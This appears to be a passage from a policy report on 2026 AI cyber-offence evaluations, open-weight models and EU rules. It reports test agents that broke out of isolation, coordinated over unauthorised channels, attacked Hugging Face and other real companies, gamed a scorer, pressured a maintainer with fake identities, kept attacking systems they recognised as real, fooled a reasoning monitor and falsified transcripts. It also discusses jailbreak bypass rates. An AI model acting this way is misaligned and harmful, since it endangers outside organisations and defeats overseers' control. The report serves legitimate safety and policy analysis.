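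Evidence from stronger models is mixed on how much the harness matters. Riegler and colleagues cite work on a system called AgentFlow, in which the same model's success rate on 89 general computing tasks ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the harness. But on Zero Energy, the choice of model determined whether all completed runs succeeded or none did. The Astra models also built tools for themselves, work that harness designers used to do. The harness may matter less as models take over more of that work, although nobody has shown this yet.

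For now, attackers benefit from good harnesses. In November, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-driven attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency largely blamed widely available hacking frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses. Testing the models without a harness might have given little warning of the rise.

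The way responses are graded can distort results as much as the harness can. In a second experiment, Riegler and colleagues used five copies of the small model to make 225 jailbreak attempts on each of two older models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. An automated judge counted 60.9% of the attempts on GPT-4o and 40% of those on Claude as successes. One of the researchers then read every response the judge had counted as a success, and found that 45.8% of all attempts on GPT-4o, but none on Claude, had produced harmful content that someone could act on. The judge had often counted refusals as successes because they were laid out like answers.

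One person did this reading once, with no record of the individual decisions, so nobody can check whether a second reader would have agreed. Three automated graders that used a stricter published rubric gave Claude a rate between about 2% and 12%, and all three still rated GPT-4o far worse. The exact figures are uncertain, but a buyer who rejected every model with a jailbreak rate above 30% would have turned down both models and never learned that one of them had given no usable help.

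A statement such as "this model can take over a company network" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the model version, the harness, the budget, the test and how the test was marked. Riegler and colleagues want developers to disclose these conditions and to publish capability results as lower bounds. They also concede to supporters of access controls that restricting who may use a model is a reasonable precaution if its developer can't know how much more outsiders will get out of it.

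### What a test result can change

An evaluation's value as a control depends on the decisions people base on it, because testing alone restricts nothing. In 2024, the US and UK institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model and warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that the model was safe or appropriate for release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

Several decisions in 2026 followed from test results, mostly from the developers' own tests. The clearest case came in August, when OpenAI delayed Astra's release after preliminary evaluations left a Critical rating possible. The result led to a delay because OpenAI's framework had already defined that level. Test results can also lead a developer to relax a control, as when Anthropic put looser filters on Opus 5 after finding it weaker at building exploits. A government tester's results mattered in June, when CAISI assessed Fable 5's safeguards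 before the American export order ended.

AISI's clearest effect has been on advice to defenders. On 1 December, the day AISI published the Zero Energy results, the NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. The NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk, expose less to the internet and install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Such advice is a useful response to a capability test because it does not depend on the developer's cooperation and also protects against attackers who use other models.

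It is harder to tell whether AISI's results changed a release. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before OpenAI launched it. OpenAI told The Guardian that it released the model with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cyber help and extra vetting for broader access. The timing suggests that AISI's results may have influenced these measures, but OpenAI already had reason to take them because it had rated the previous Astra model Critical in September.

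Tests of restricted models can also warn defenders about capabilities that others will soon be able to download. In July, AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. Mythos 5 was released in June, and the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched it on the newer ranges, became available in November. Defenders who took Mythos 5's results seriously therefore had about five months to prepare.

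A warning from these tests is less useful if it comes late. AISI published its Zero Energy result almost three months after GPT-6 Astra was released. Part of the delay is hard to avoid, because a good cyber range takes months to build and the test runs can take days.

Testing models at full strength is also risky, because the tester has to give a capable model tools and a reason to attack. The AI Security Institute disclosed in August that agents had acted against real people and organisations outside the test during an exercise with seven models and 122 runs on two ranges.

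## Cyber evaluations that reached real systems

AISI's agents reached people outside a test in 2026, and so did models under evaluation at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, which broke into other organisations' systems. The testers were trying to find out how dangerous the models were, but they exposed outsiders to that danger in the process.

### The Hugging Face incident

In early July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, the test in which a model must turn known flaws into working exploits. Each agent was supposed to work alone on an isolated virtual computer with no internet access. Some got around the isolation, exchanged messages and, from 11 July, attacked Hugging Face together.

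Most of what outsiders know about the scale of the attack comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Around 700 of these agents joined the attack.

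According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the only customer material the agents had reached was a set of solutions to ExploitGym and a related test. The agents also broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and later gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

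An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release carried out most of this activity. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, accounted for roughly 5% of it.

The agents were apparently trying to pass the test. By OpenAI's count, its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other, and some were impossible to solve as intended. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answer to any task without solving it, but they believed the automated scorer would check how they had got the answer. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI gives more weight to their search for ready-made solutions, which METR also identified as a reason.

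OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check, so the agents could have cheated successfully days earlier. The break-in did not raise their scores.

METR took no payment for the investigation, though it used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. OpenAI decided which dates and questions the investigators could cover and could redact non-public information. The investigators spent six days at its offices and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in affected some of their editorial decisions. The figures for scale are probably sound, since they come largely from the messages themselves. The account of motives is less certain because it depends on the reasons the agents wrote down.

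### Missed warnings

According to KQED, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI began to investigate after a security alert on 19 July, made the connection the next day and announced it on 21 July.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop its agents. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the unauthorised message exchange and agents on the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about similar activity, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, the agents overloaded an internal service and caused an outage. OpenAI's security team closed the route it knew about and rebuilt the service. The leaders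 of that response did not know about the message exchange, and testing resumed. By 8 July, the agents had found another way through.

OpenAI also had monitors that read its models' chain of thought, but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that the system it was using in August would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had already used lessons from the incident to improve its monitoring. An alert also helps only if somebody then stops the test, which did not happen on 27 June.

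### A shared mistake at a testing company

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs that found three incidents across six runs. All three occurred in environments that the testing company Irregular had built. Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompt also set no limits on where Claude could look for the hidden string it had to retrieve.

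Three models ended up attacking real organisations:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it recognised that the system was real and carried on.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published malicious code on a public software registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, but it then concluded that it was in a simulation.
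- **An unreleased research model** broke into a company's application. It stopped once it worked out that the company was real.

Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

The review missed a fourth case, from January, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into real systems. Anthropic found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR, which is to investigate all four incidents. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including some from training. A first scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Anthropic found no other case as serious.

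Irregular, which also worked for other developers, says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that its staff had believed the fictional company's name matched no real organisation, and that the mistake affected several customers. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that one was OpenAI, whose models broke into a real website that shared the fictional company's name.

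Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing. Irregular called this the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" as Anthropic's, according to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026). Developers hire outside testers partly to get an independent view of their models, but here a shared supplier let one mistake affect at least three developers.

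### An open connection at AISI

AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the conditions a human attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on people being alert. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving the test on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and stopped every run within an hour.

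### What the cases have in common

The testers had switched off the developers' usual filters in all of these tests, so protecting outsiders depended on isolation, instructions and the models' own conduct.

| Tests | Isolation | Instructions | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ExploitGym runs | models broke through it | exploit a given program | Hugging Face caught the intrusion before OpenAI knew of it |
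| Anthropic's tests with Irregular | left open by mistake | no limits on where to search | Anthropic's own reviews, up to seven months later |
| AISI's cyber ranges | internet access allowed | named systems in and out of scope | AISI's security team, after three days |

AISI's instructions were the most explicit. OpenAI notes that the prompt identified the networks in the exercise and named several systems outside it. But AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, and no technical barrier enforced its limits. Better instructions might still have helped Anthropic, which thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had said which systems were in scope.

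### Containment or conduct

Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people running OpenAI's tests. They argue that the models followed instructions to find complex paths through a computer system, and that OpenAI had not reliably enforced any boundaries on the search.

OpenAI's findings give this reading some support. In a test it built after the incident, its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when the test used ChatGPT's instructions and harness. Anthropic also believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

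In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a failure to make the model behave as its developer intends. It withdrew that judgement in September, saying it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's researchers restarted the model from various points in the incident and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

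Anthropic now describes two faults in its models. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other is recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm. The retraction is persuasive partly because Anthropic gave up a more comfortable explanation, a misconfigured environment at a supplier.

Models behaved differently in the same situation, so an open connection does not fully explain their actions. In a simulated version of a misconfigured test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so they might behave better on the real internet. According to Willison (2026), Google's model broke into a real company's systems in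 three cases, and each time it stopped once it had determined that the company was real.

Some of OpenAI's agents saw that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and refused to take part, while others saw this and joined in anyway. One agent hesitated until another, which had no authority to do so, gave it permission.

Difficult tasks made such behaviour more likely but do not fully explain it. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules, but agents also targeted outsiders in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

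None of this evidence suggests the models had hostile aims of their own. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, and Greenblatt reports that OpenAI's agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, though they worked hard to deceive the scorer. But a model that recognises a real company and keeps attacking it is behaving badly, whoever left the connection open. Better containment would have protected the victims in most of these cases, but testers can't rely on it alone, because OpenAI's agents broke through isolation that the company had tested.

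### What testers changed

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it uses tools in training or evaluating a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After an alert of the highest severity, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI has also set clearer rules about who can stop a test and who can approve a restart, which might have changed the outcome in June and early July.

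OpenAI is also changing how it trains its models. Attempts to cheat and to communicate without permission had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the attack, and the training had reinforced some of the cheating. OpenAI is now building training tasks that reward a model for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible. It paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold at the end of August.

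Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day its review began. It has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before running unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Its pre-release tests now include a misconfigured exercise that the model cannot solve within the permitted scope.

AISI is adding finer internet access controls to its cyber ranges, along with monitoring that can block actions during a run. It wants to avoid making the ranges much less realistic. A model with no internet access has fewer ways to cause harm, but testing it that way may understate what an attacker could do with it.

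Monitoring can also fail. When Anthropic ran its new monitors on the old transcripts, one that reads the reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's argument that it was in a simulation led the monitor to the same conclusion. The monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. The transcripts may also be unreliable. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of those it evaluated, though only in small trials.

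### California's suit

State officials had begun to investigate OpenAI by the end of August. Alabama's attorney general opened an inquiry (Insurance Journal, *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). California announced its own in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

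California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it "knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, refused to give details of all the incidents and deceived the public about its safeguards. California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop these practices, return money that people and organisations lost, and pay up to $2,500 for each violation.

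OpenAI replied that it had investigated openly, published its findings and strengthened its safeguards. It said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

OpenAI's incident differs from the published cases at Anthropic and Meta in two ways that matter for foreseeability. Its models broke through the isolation, and its staff had seen them do something similar weeks earlier. In its defence, OpenAI can point out that it had rebuilt the affected service and that the agents then used flaws nobody knew about. The court will have to decide whether OpenAI needed to foresee the particular route its agents took, or only that they would look for another one.

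Anthropic received no comparable warnings before its incidents, but this does not show that it was more careful, since one of the incidents went unnoticed for seven months. If courts treat early warnings as evidence against a developer, they could penalise developers that monitor their tests closely more heavily than developers that do not.

### Risk before release

The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack in July had no customers, so restrictions on customers could not have affected its actions. Anthropic found that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked its three main incidents, but they were switched off during the tests.

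Rules that apply when a developer releases a model have the same gap. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that regulators focus on the terms of public release and pay too little attention to how developers run and contain their models. Testing by governments and outside companies does not close the gap, and each new tester adds another place where a powerful model runs without its usual filters.

After Meta's disclosure, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called in a letter for federal testing standards, containment requirements and duties to disclose incidents. Disclosure has so far depended largely on the developer's judgement. Google knew about its three cases in July but, according to Willison, made them public only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them. It had decided they did not warrant disclosure, because its model had stopped each time and done no harm.

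## Kimi K3 and models with downloadable weights

A developer can monitor customers, check their identity and withdraw a model only while it controls the computers the model runs on. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July, according to Forkast. Anyone could then download the model, modify it and run it on computers outside Moonshot's control, without the company's knowledge.

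### The joint assessment of 23 July

Four days before Kimi K3's weights came out, the British and American government testers, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They found Kimi K3 better at cyber offence than GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that CAISI had judged probably the most capable open-weight model in this field when it came out in June. But Kimi K3 was far behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private.

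On ExploitBench, which tests exploit building, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The Decoder reported that the leading American models averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3 earned its score entirely on the steps before a full exploit and did not produce a full exploit on any of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models produced about 20 on average.

The testers also ran Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%, so the average number of steps is better evidence of the gap. Still, no model had completed the attack until Mythos Preview did in April, and by July Kimi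 K3, which anyone could soon download, had completed it too.

The assessment was preliminary. Because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, the testers ran only some of their usual tests, and their estimate of its overall cyber capability rests on ExploitBench alone. As is usual in capability tests, they switched off the closed models' safeguards. The Last Ones has a planted attack route and no defenders. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

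Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or attack the simulated network. The testers gave no refusal rate, so the model may have declined some requests. They tested it before the weights were public, when no outsider could have modified it, so the weak safeguards were Moonshot's own.

### Controls that publication removes

If the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign had run a downloaded model, Anthropic would have had no requests to inspect and no accounts to ban. Identity checks also fail, because anyone can download the model without applying for access. Nor can a developer make the people who download its model run its classifiers.

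AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* adds that the loss is permanent. When Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's filters in June, Anthropic could train a new classifier and apply it to every user. A developer that discovers a similar problem in a model with downloadable weights can release a better version, but people who prefer the old one can keep using it.

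Refusals are still present in downloaded weights because the developer trains them into the model, but AISI describes this training as often easy to reverse. Many open-weight models also refuse very little to begin with. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks in tests by the safety non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

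Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, did have some safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques bypassed them between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but AISI, which has no commercial stake, also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of open-weight models. Stronger refusals would still be worth having because they might deter casual users who lack the skill to remove them, though they would not deter an intelligence service.

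### Controls that remain

Testing is still possible before a model's weights are published, and only then can the results change the decision to publish them. The assessment of Kimi K3 came out before Moonshot published the weights, and Moonshot published them anyway. The decision was defensible on those results, because Kimi K3 was only moderately better than a model that people could already download.

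Outsiders can train a published model further, which they mostly can't do with closed models, so a developer's test of this kind shows the least that others will be able to do with the weights. Z.ai's releases suggest how much further training can add. KrASIA reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double GLM-5.2's 24.4%, although both use the same base model. The two releases were about two months apart.

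Staged release also reduces risk only until the last stage. While a developer still hosts the model itself, it can monitor its use and withdraw it if something goes wrong, but a few days or weeks leave little time to learn much. In August, Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The model was generally available by late September, which gave the partners a head start of several weeks at most. Moonshot waited eleven days with Kimi K3.

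Companies that host open-weight models could restore some of the lost controls. The largest models need expensive hardware, so many users pay someone else to run them. A host can check customers, monitor traffic and close accounts, much as Anthropic does. This would stop attackers who want the convenience of a hosted model. But an attacker who is turned away can look for a less careful host or run the model on rented or stolen computers, so the measure depends on many companies in many countries taking part.

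Patching protects against attackers whatever model they use, but open-weight models have shortened the time available to do it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October experiment with Firefox, whose developers publish a fix in the source code before the updated browser reaches users. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. For a popular program, even the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it is therefore now dangerous. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) points out that an attacker would still have had to get people to visit a malicious website.

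### How long the head start lasts

Restricting a model gives defenders a head start that lasts about as long as open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Barry estimated this lag for the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

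Epoch AI had used the same kind of index in June to judge Mythos Preview. The lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open-weight model matching it.

The estimated lag of six to seven months is probably less precise than it sounds, because the June estimate of Mythos Preview's lead over the trend had a confidence interval ten months wide. The lag may also be shorter for finding vulnerabilities, since most of the tests measure exploit development and Z.ai acknowledges that GLM-5.3 is better at finding and confirming vulnerabilities than at exploiting them in depth.

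The lag also depends on when it is calculated. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) shows this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, using an index of general ability. When Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, the model matched a closed model that was 64 days old. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

AISI compared models on its own tests and got similar results for cyber offence:

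| Estimate | Open-weight model | Closed models at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July, isolated tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, July, cyber ranges | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| Barry, October, combined tests | GLM-5.3 | best closed models on the index | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December, cyber ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 | about 5 months |

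AISI considers its July result from the ranges weaker evidence than its result from isolated tasks, because there were few ranges. Through most of 2025 it had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. A separate study by Lyptus Research, which The Decoder reported, used 291 tasks and found a lag of about 5.7 months. These estimates share some models and methods, but they agree well enough to make a lag of roughly four to seven months credible.

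AISI estimated in February that time horizons double every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four months behind the leading model can handle tasks a little over half as long, and a model seven months behind can handle tasks about a third as long.

The lag in general ability seems shorter. Epoch AI puts it at four months on average since January 2026. One possible reason for the difference is that some closed developers have trained models specifically for security work, as OpenAI did with its Cyber models, and open-weight developers have done less of this.

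AISI warned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since done so. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that it completed the attack once on a harder version of the range called Doing Life, while Mythos 5 came close but never finished. A successful attack cost about $42. These results show that the two models are close, but there were too few attempts to tell whether Kimi K3.1 Pro is better.

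OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If the lag holds, an open-weight model should match it between January and April 2027. The NCSC also expects the capabilities of today's best closed models to reach open-weight models in 2027.

By this measure, restricting Mythos Preview delayed wider access to its level of capability by about five months. Anthropic announced the model in April, and by late September Fasano and colleagues wrote that similarly capable models "have now arrived". In June, Anthropic had expected many companies to need another 6 to 12 months to reach that level. The comparison may overstate GLM-5.3's abilities, though. In tests by the company Irregular, it completed only 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best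 result for an openly available model, but the leading closed models did better.

Defenders could have gained five months at most, and in November most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects still had no known patch.

### How much distillation shortens the lag

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers, which lets a developer benefit from a competitor's work without repeating all of it. American officials have accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, and The Decoder suggested that this might explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at exploits. This is plausible because Fable's filters block requests to write exploits, so a model trained on its answers could learn a lot about programming but very little about exploitation.

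People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) quotes an unnamed American official who said that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

Z.ai gives a different explanation for GLM-5.3, calling the model's cyber skills "emergent" and saying they appeared as the company expanded reinforcement learning. GLM-5.3 also improved greatly at coding, which fits the pattern of Anthropic's Opus models. Z.ai has an obvious interest in denying that it copied anyone, and a developer can combine copying with reinforcement learning. Axios, by contrast, described Chinese developers as deliberately tuning their open-weight models for cyber tasks.

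Kimi K3.1 Pro's performance is evidence against the strongest version of the American claim. It matched Mythos 5 on attacks that Fable's filters should have kept out of any distilled training data. Moonshot could still have used Fable's other answers to train the model in general coding and persistence, which also help with attacks. Preventing distillation would therefore probably lengthen the lag, but it is unclear whether by weeks or months. If the effect is large, restricting access to a closed model has the added benefit of preventing competitors from training on its answers.

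### Open weights in the hands of defenders

Defenders have good reasons to want models they can download. In June, the American export-control order cut vetted defenders off from Mythos 5 within hours, and no government can cut a hospital off in that way from a copy on its own computers. AISI also points out that a provider cannot change or retire a downloaded model. A security team that runs its own model can examine unpatched flaws without sending them to another company.

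Open weights also help people whom vetting leaves out, such as independent bug hunters and researchers who work under a pseudonym. They help people who cannot afford a closed model, too, though attackers benefit from the same lower prices. In AISI's tests, a full run on a cyber range cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

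Publishing a model's weights also makes independent testing easier. Results on GLM-5.3 came out within weeks of each other from CAISI, Irregular, Epoch AI and Anthropic, a competitor of the model's developer. Outsiders need the developer's permission to test a closed model with its safeguards switched off, and some safety research is impossible without the weights.

Some writers go further and doubt that restricting closed models achieves much. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that open-weight models had already closed the gap. That was premature, since a month later Kimi K3 could not produce any full exploits on ExploitBench. But the argument is stronger now that anyone can download a model comparable to Mythos 5.

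Lambert, who writes about open models, claimed in the autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos itself had leaked in April. When Lambert made the claim, GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month, and Lambert saw little public evidence of new harm. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in widely used software, which some people called "Black October", followed shortly afterwards. Lambert largely stood by the claim but admitted being nervous about it, and said "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period of repairs.

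The evidence since September is inconclusive. A wave of disclosures can mean that defenders are finding flaws first. The rise in AI-driven attacks that the NCSC reported in November began around the time GLM-5.3 became generally available, but the agency did not blame open models alone. Open-weight models have probably made some attacks cheaper and more common, but so far they have not caused the disaster that the most worried commentators predicted would follow a leak of Mythos.

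### The case for delay

The main argument for waiting is that publication is irreversible. A developer that holds back the weights for six months can still publish them if the danger proves exaggerated, but once it has published, it can do nothing about the existing copies if criminals use the model to attack hospitals. Waiting keeps the model from defenders who need it, but developers can reduce this problem by giving vetted users early access, as Z.ai tried to do with its security partners.

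One developer's delay protects people only until another developer publishes an equivalent model. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek compete in this market, and Amazon joined the American developers in it on 1 December with Ergo. By Raschka's measure of general ability, Ergo matches Claude Fable 5, which the American government in June considered too dangerous for foreigners.

The benefit of delaying a release therefore depends on how far the model is ahead of what people can already download. Holding back Kimi K3 in July would have achieved little, because GLM-5.2 was not far behind and neither was very good at exploits. GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's exploit score, so giving selected defenders longer access before its release would have been more useful, provided they used it to repair software. The same reasoning applies to the first open-weight model that can match GPT-6 Astra,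 and its developer may have to decide within months whether to delay its release.

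## Legal duties and voluntary commitments in the EU and the United States

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview and OpenAI delayed Astra voluntarily, but two laws make some safety measures mandatory. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish safety rules and follow them. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, covers some of the same measures but is voluntary.

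### The AI Act's duties

The AI Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with *systemic risk*, meaning models with "high-impact capabilities" that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, though a developer can try to rebut this presumption. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less computing power as having systemic risk, based on criteria such as its benchmark results, autonomy and number of users.

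Article 55 gives the developer of such a model four duties:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and attack

These duties have applied since August 2025. The Commission has published a template for incident reports, and filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains.

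### Cyber offence in the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, lists four risks that signatories must assess for every model with systemic risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Article 55 does not mention cyber offence.

The Code describes the cyber risk as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure. A model can do this by making attacks much easier or much more damaging, for instance by automating the search for vulnerabilities or the writing of exploits.

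Signatories must decide in advance how much of this risk they will accept, and may go ahead with a model only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. Each company sets its own limit, so two signatories could reach different decisions about equally dangerous models. Signatories must test their models with techniques that match what realistic attackers could use, and normally bring in independent evaluators. If a model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, they have five days to send a first report, or two if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure.

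Signing is voluntary, but Article 55 binds every developer that puts such a model on the EU market. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that a developer that does not sign has to comply in another way.

### What the AI Office can do, and what it has done

The AI Office could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes its powers. The Office can request information, evaluate a model and demand access for that purpose. It can also order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall it. Before issuing such an order, the Office usually holds talks in which the developer can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding.

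Fines go up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also impose them for misleading answers or for refusing access to a model.

So far, the AI Office has publicly used only its power to request information, partly about cyber issues. It sent the first formal requests on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the office asked developers how they prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access outside evaluators get, and how they monitor use after release.

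In October, the Commission said it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their models broke into other organisations' systems. It had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes further questions in November about the number of incidents, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed. By early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

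A Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. It has not announced any such order. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra by then, apparently with the developers' voluntary agreement.

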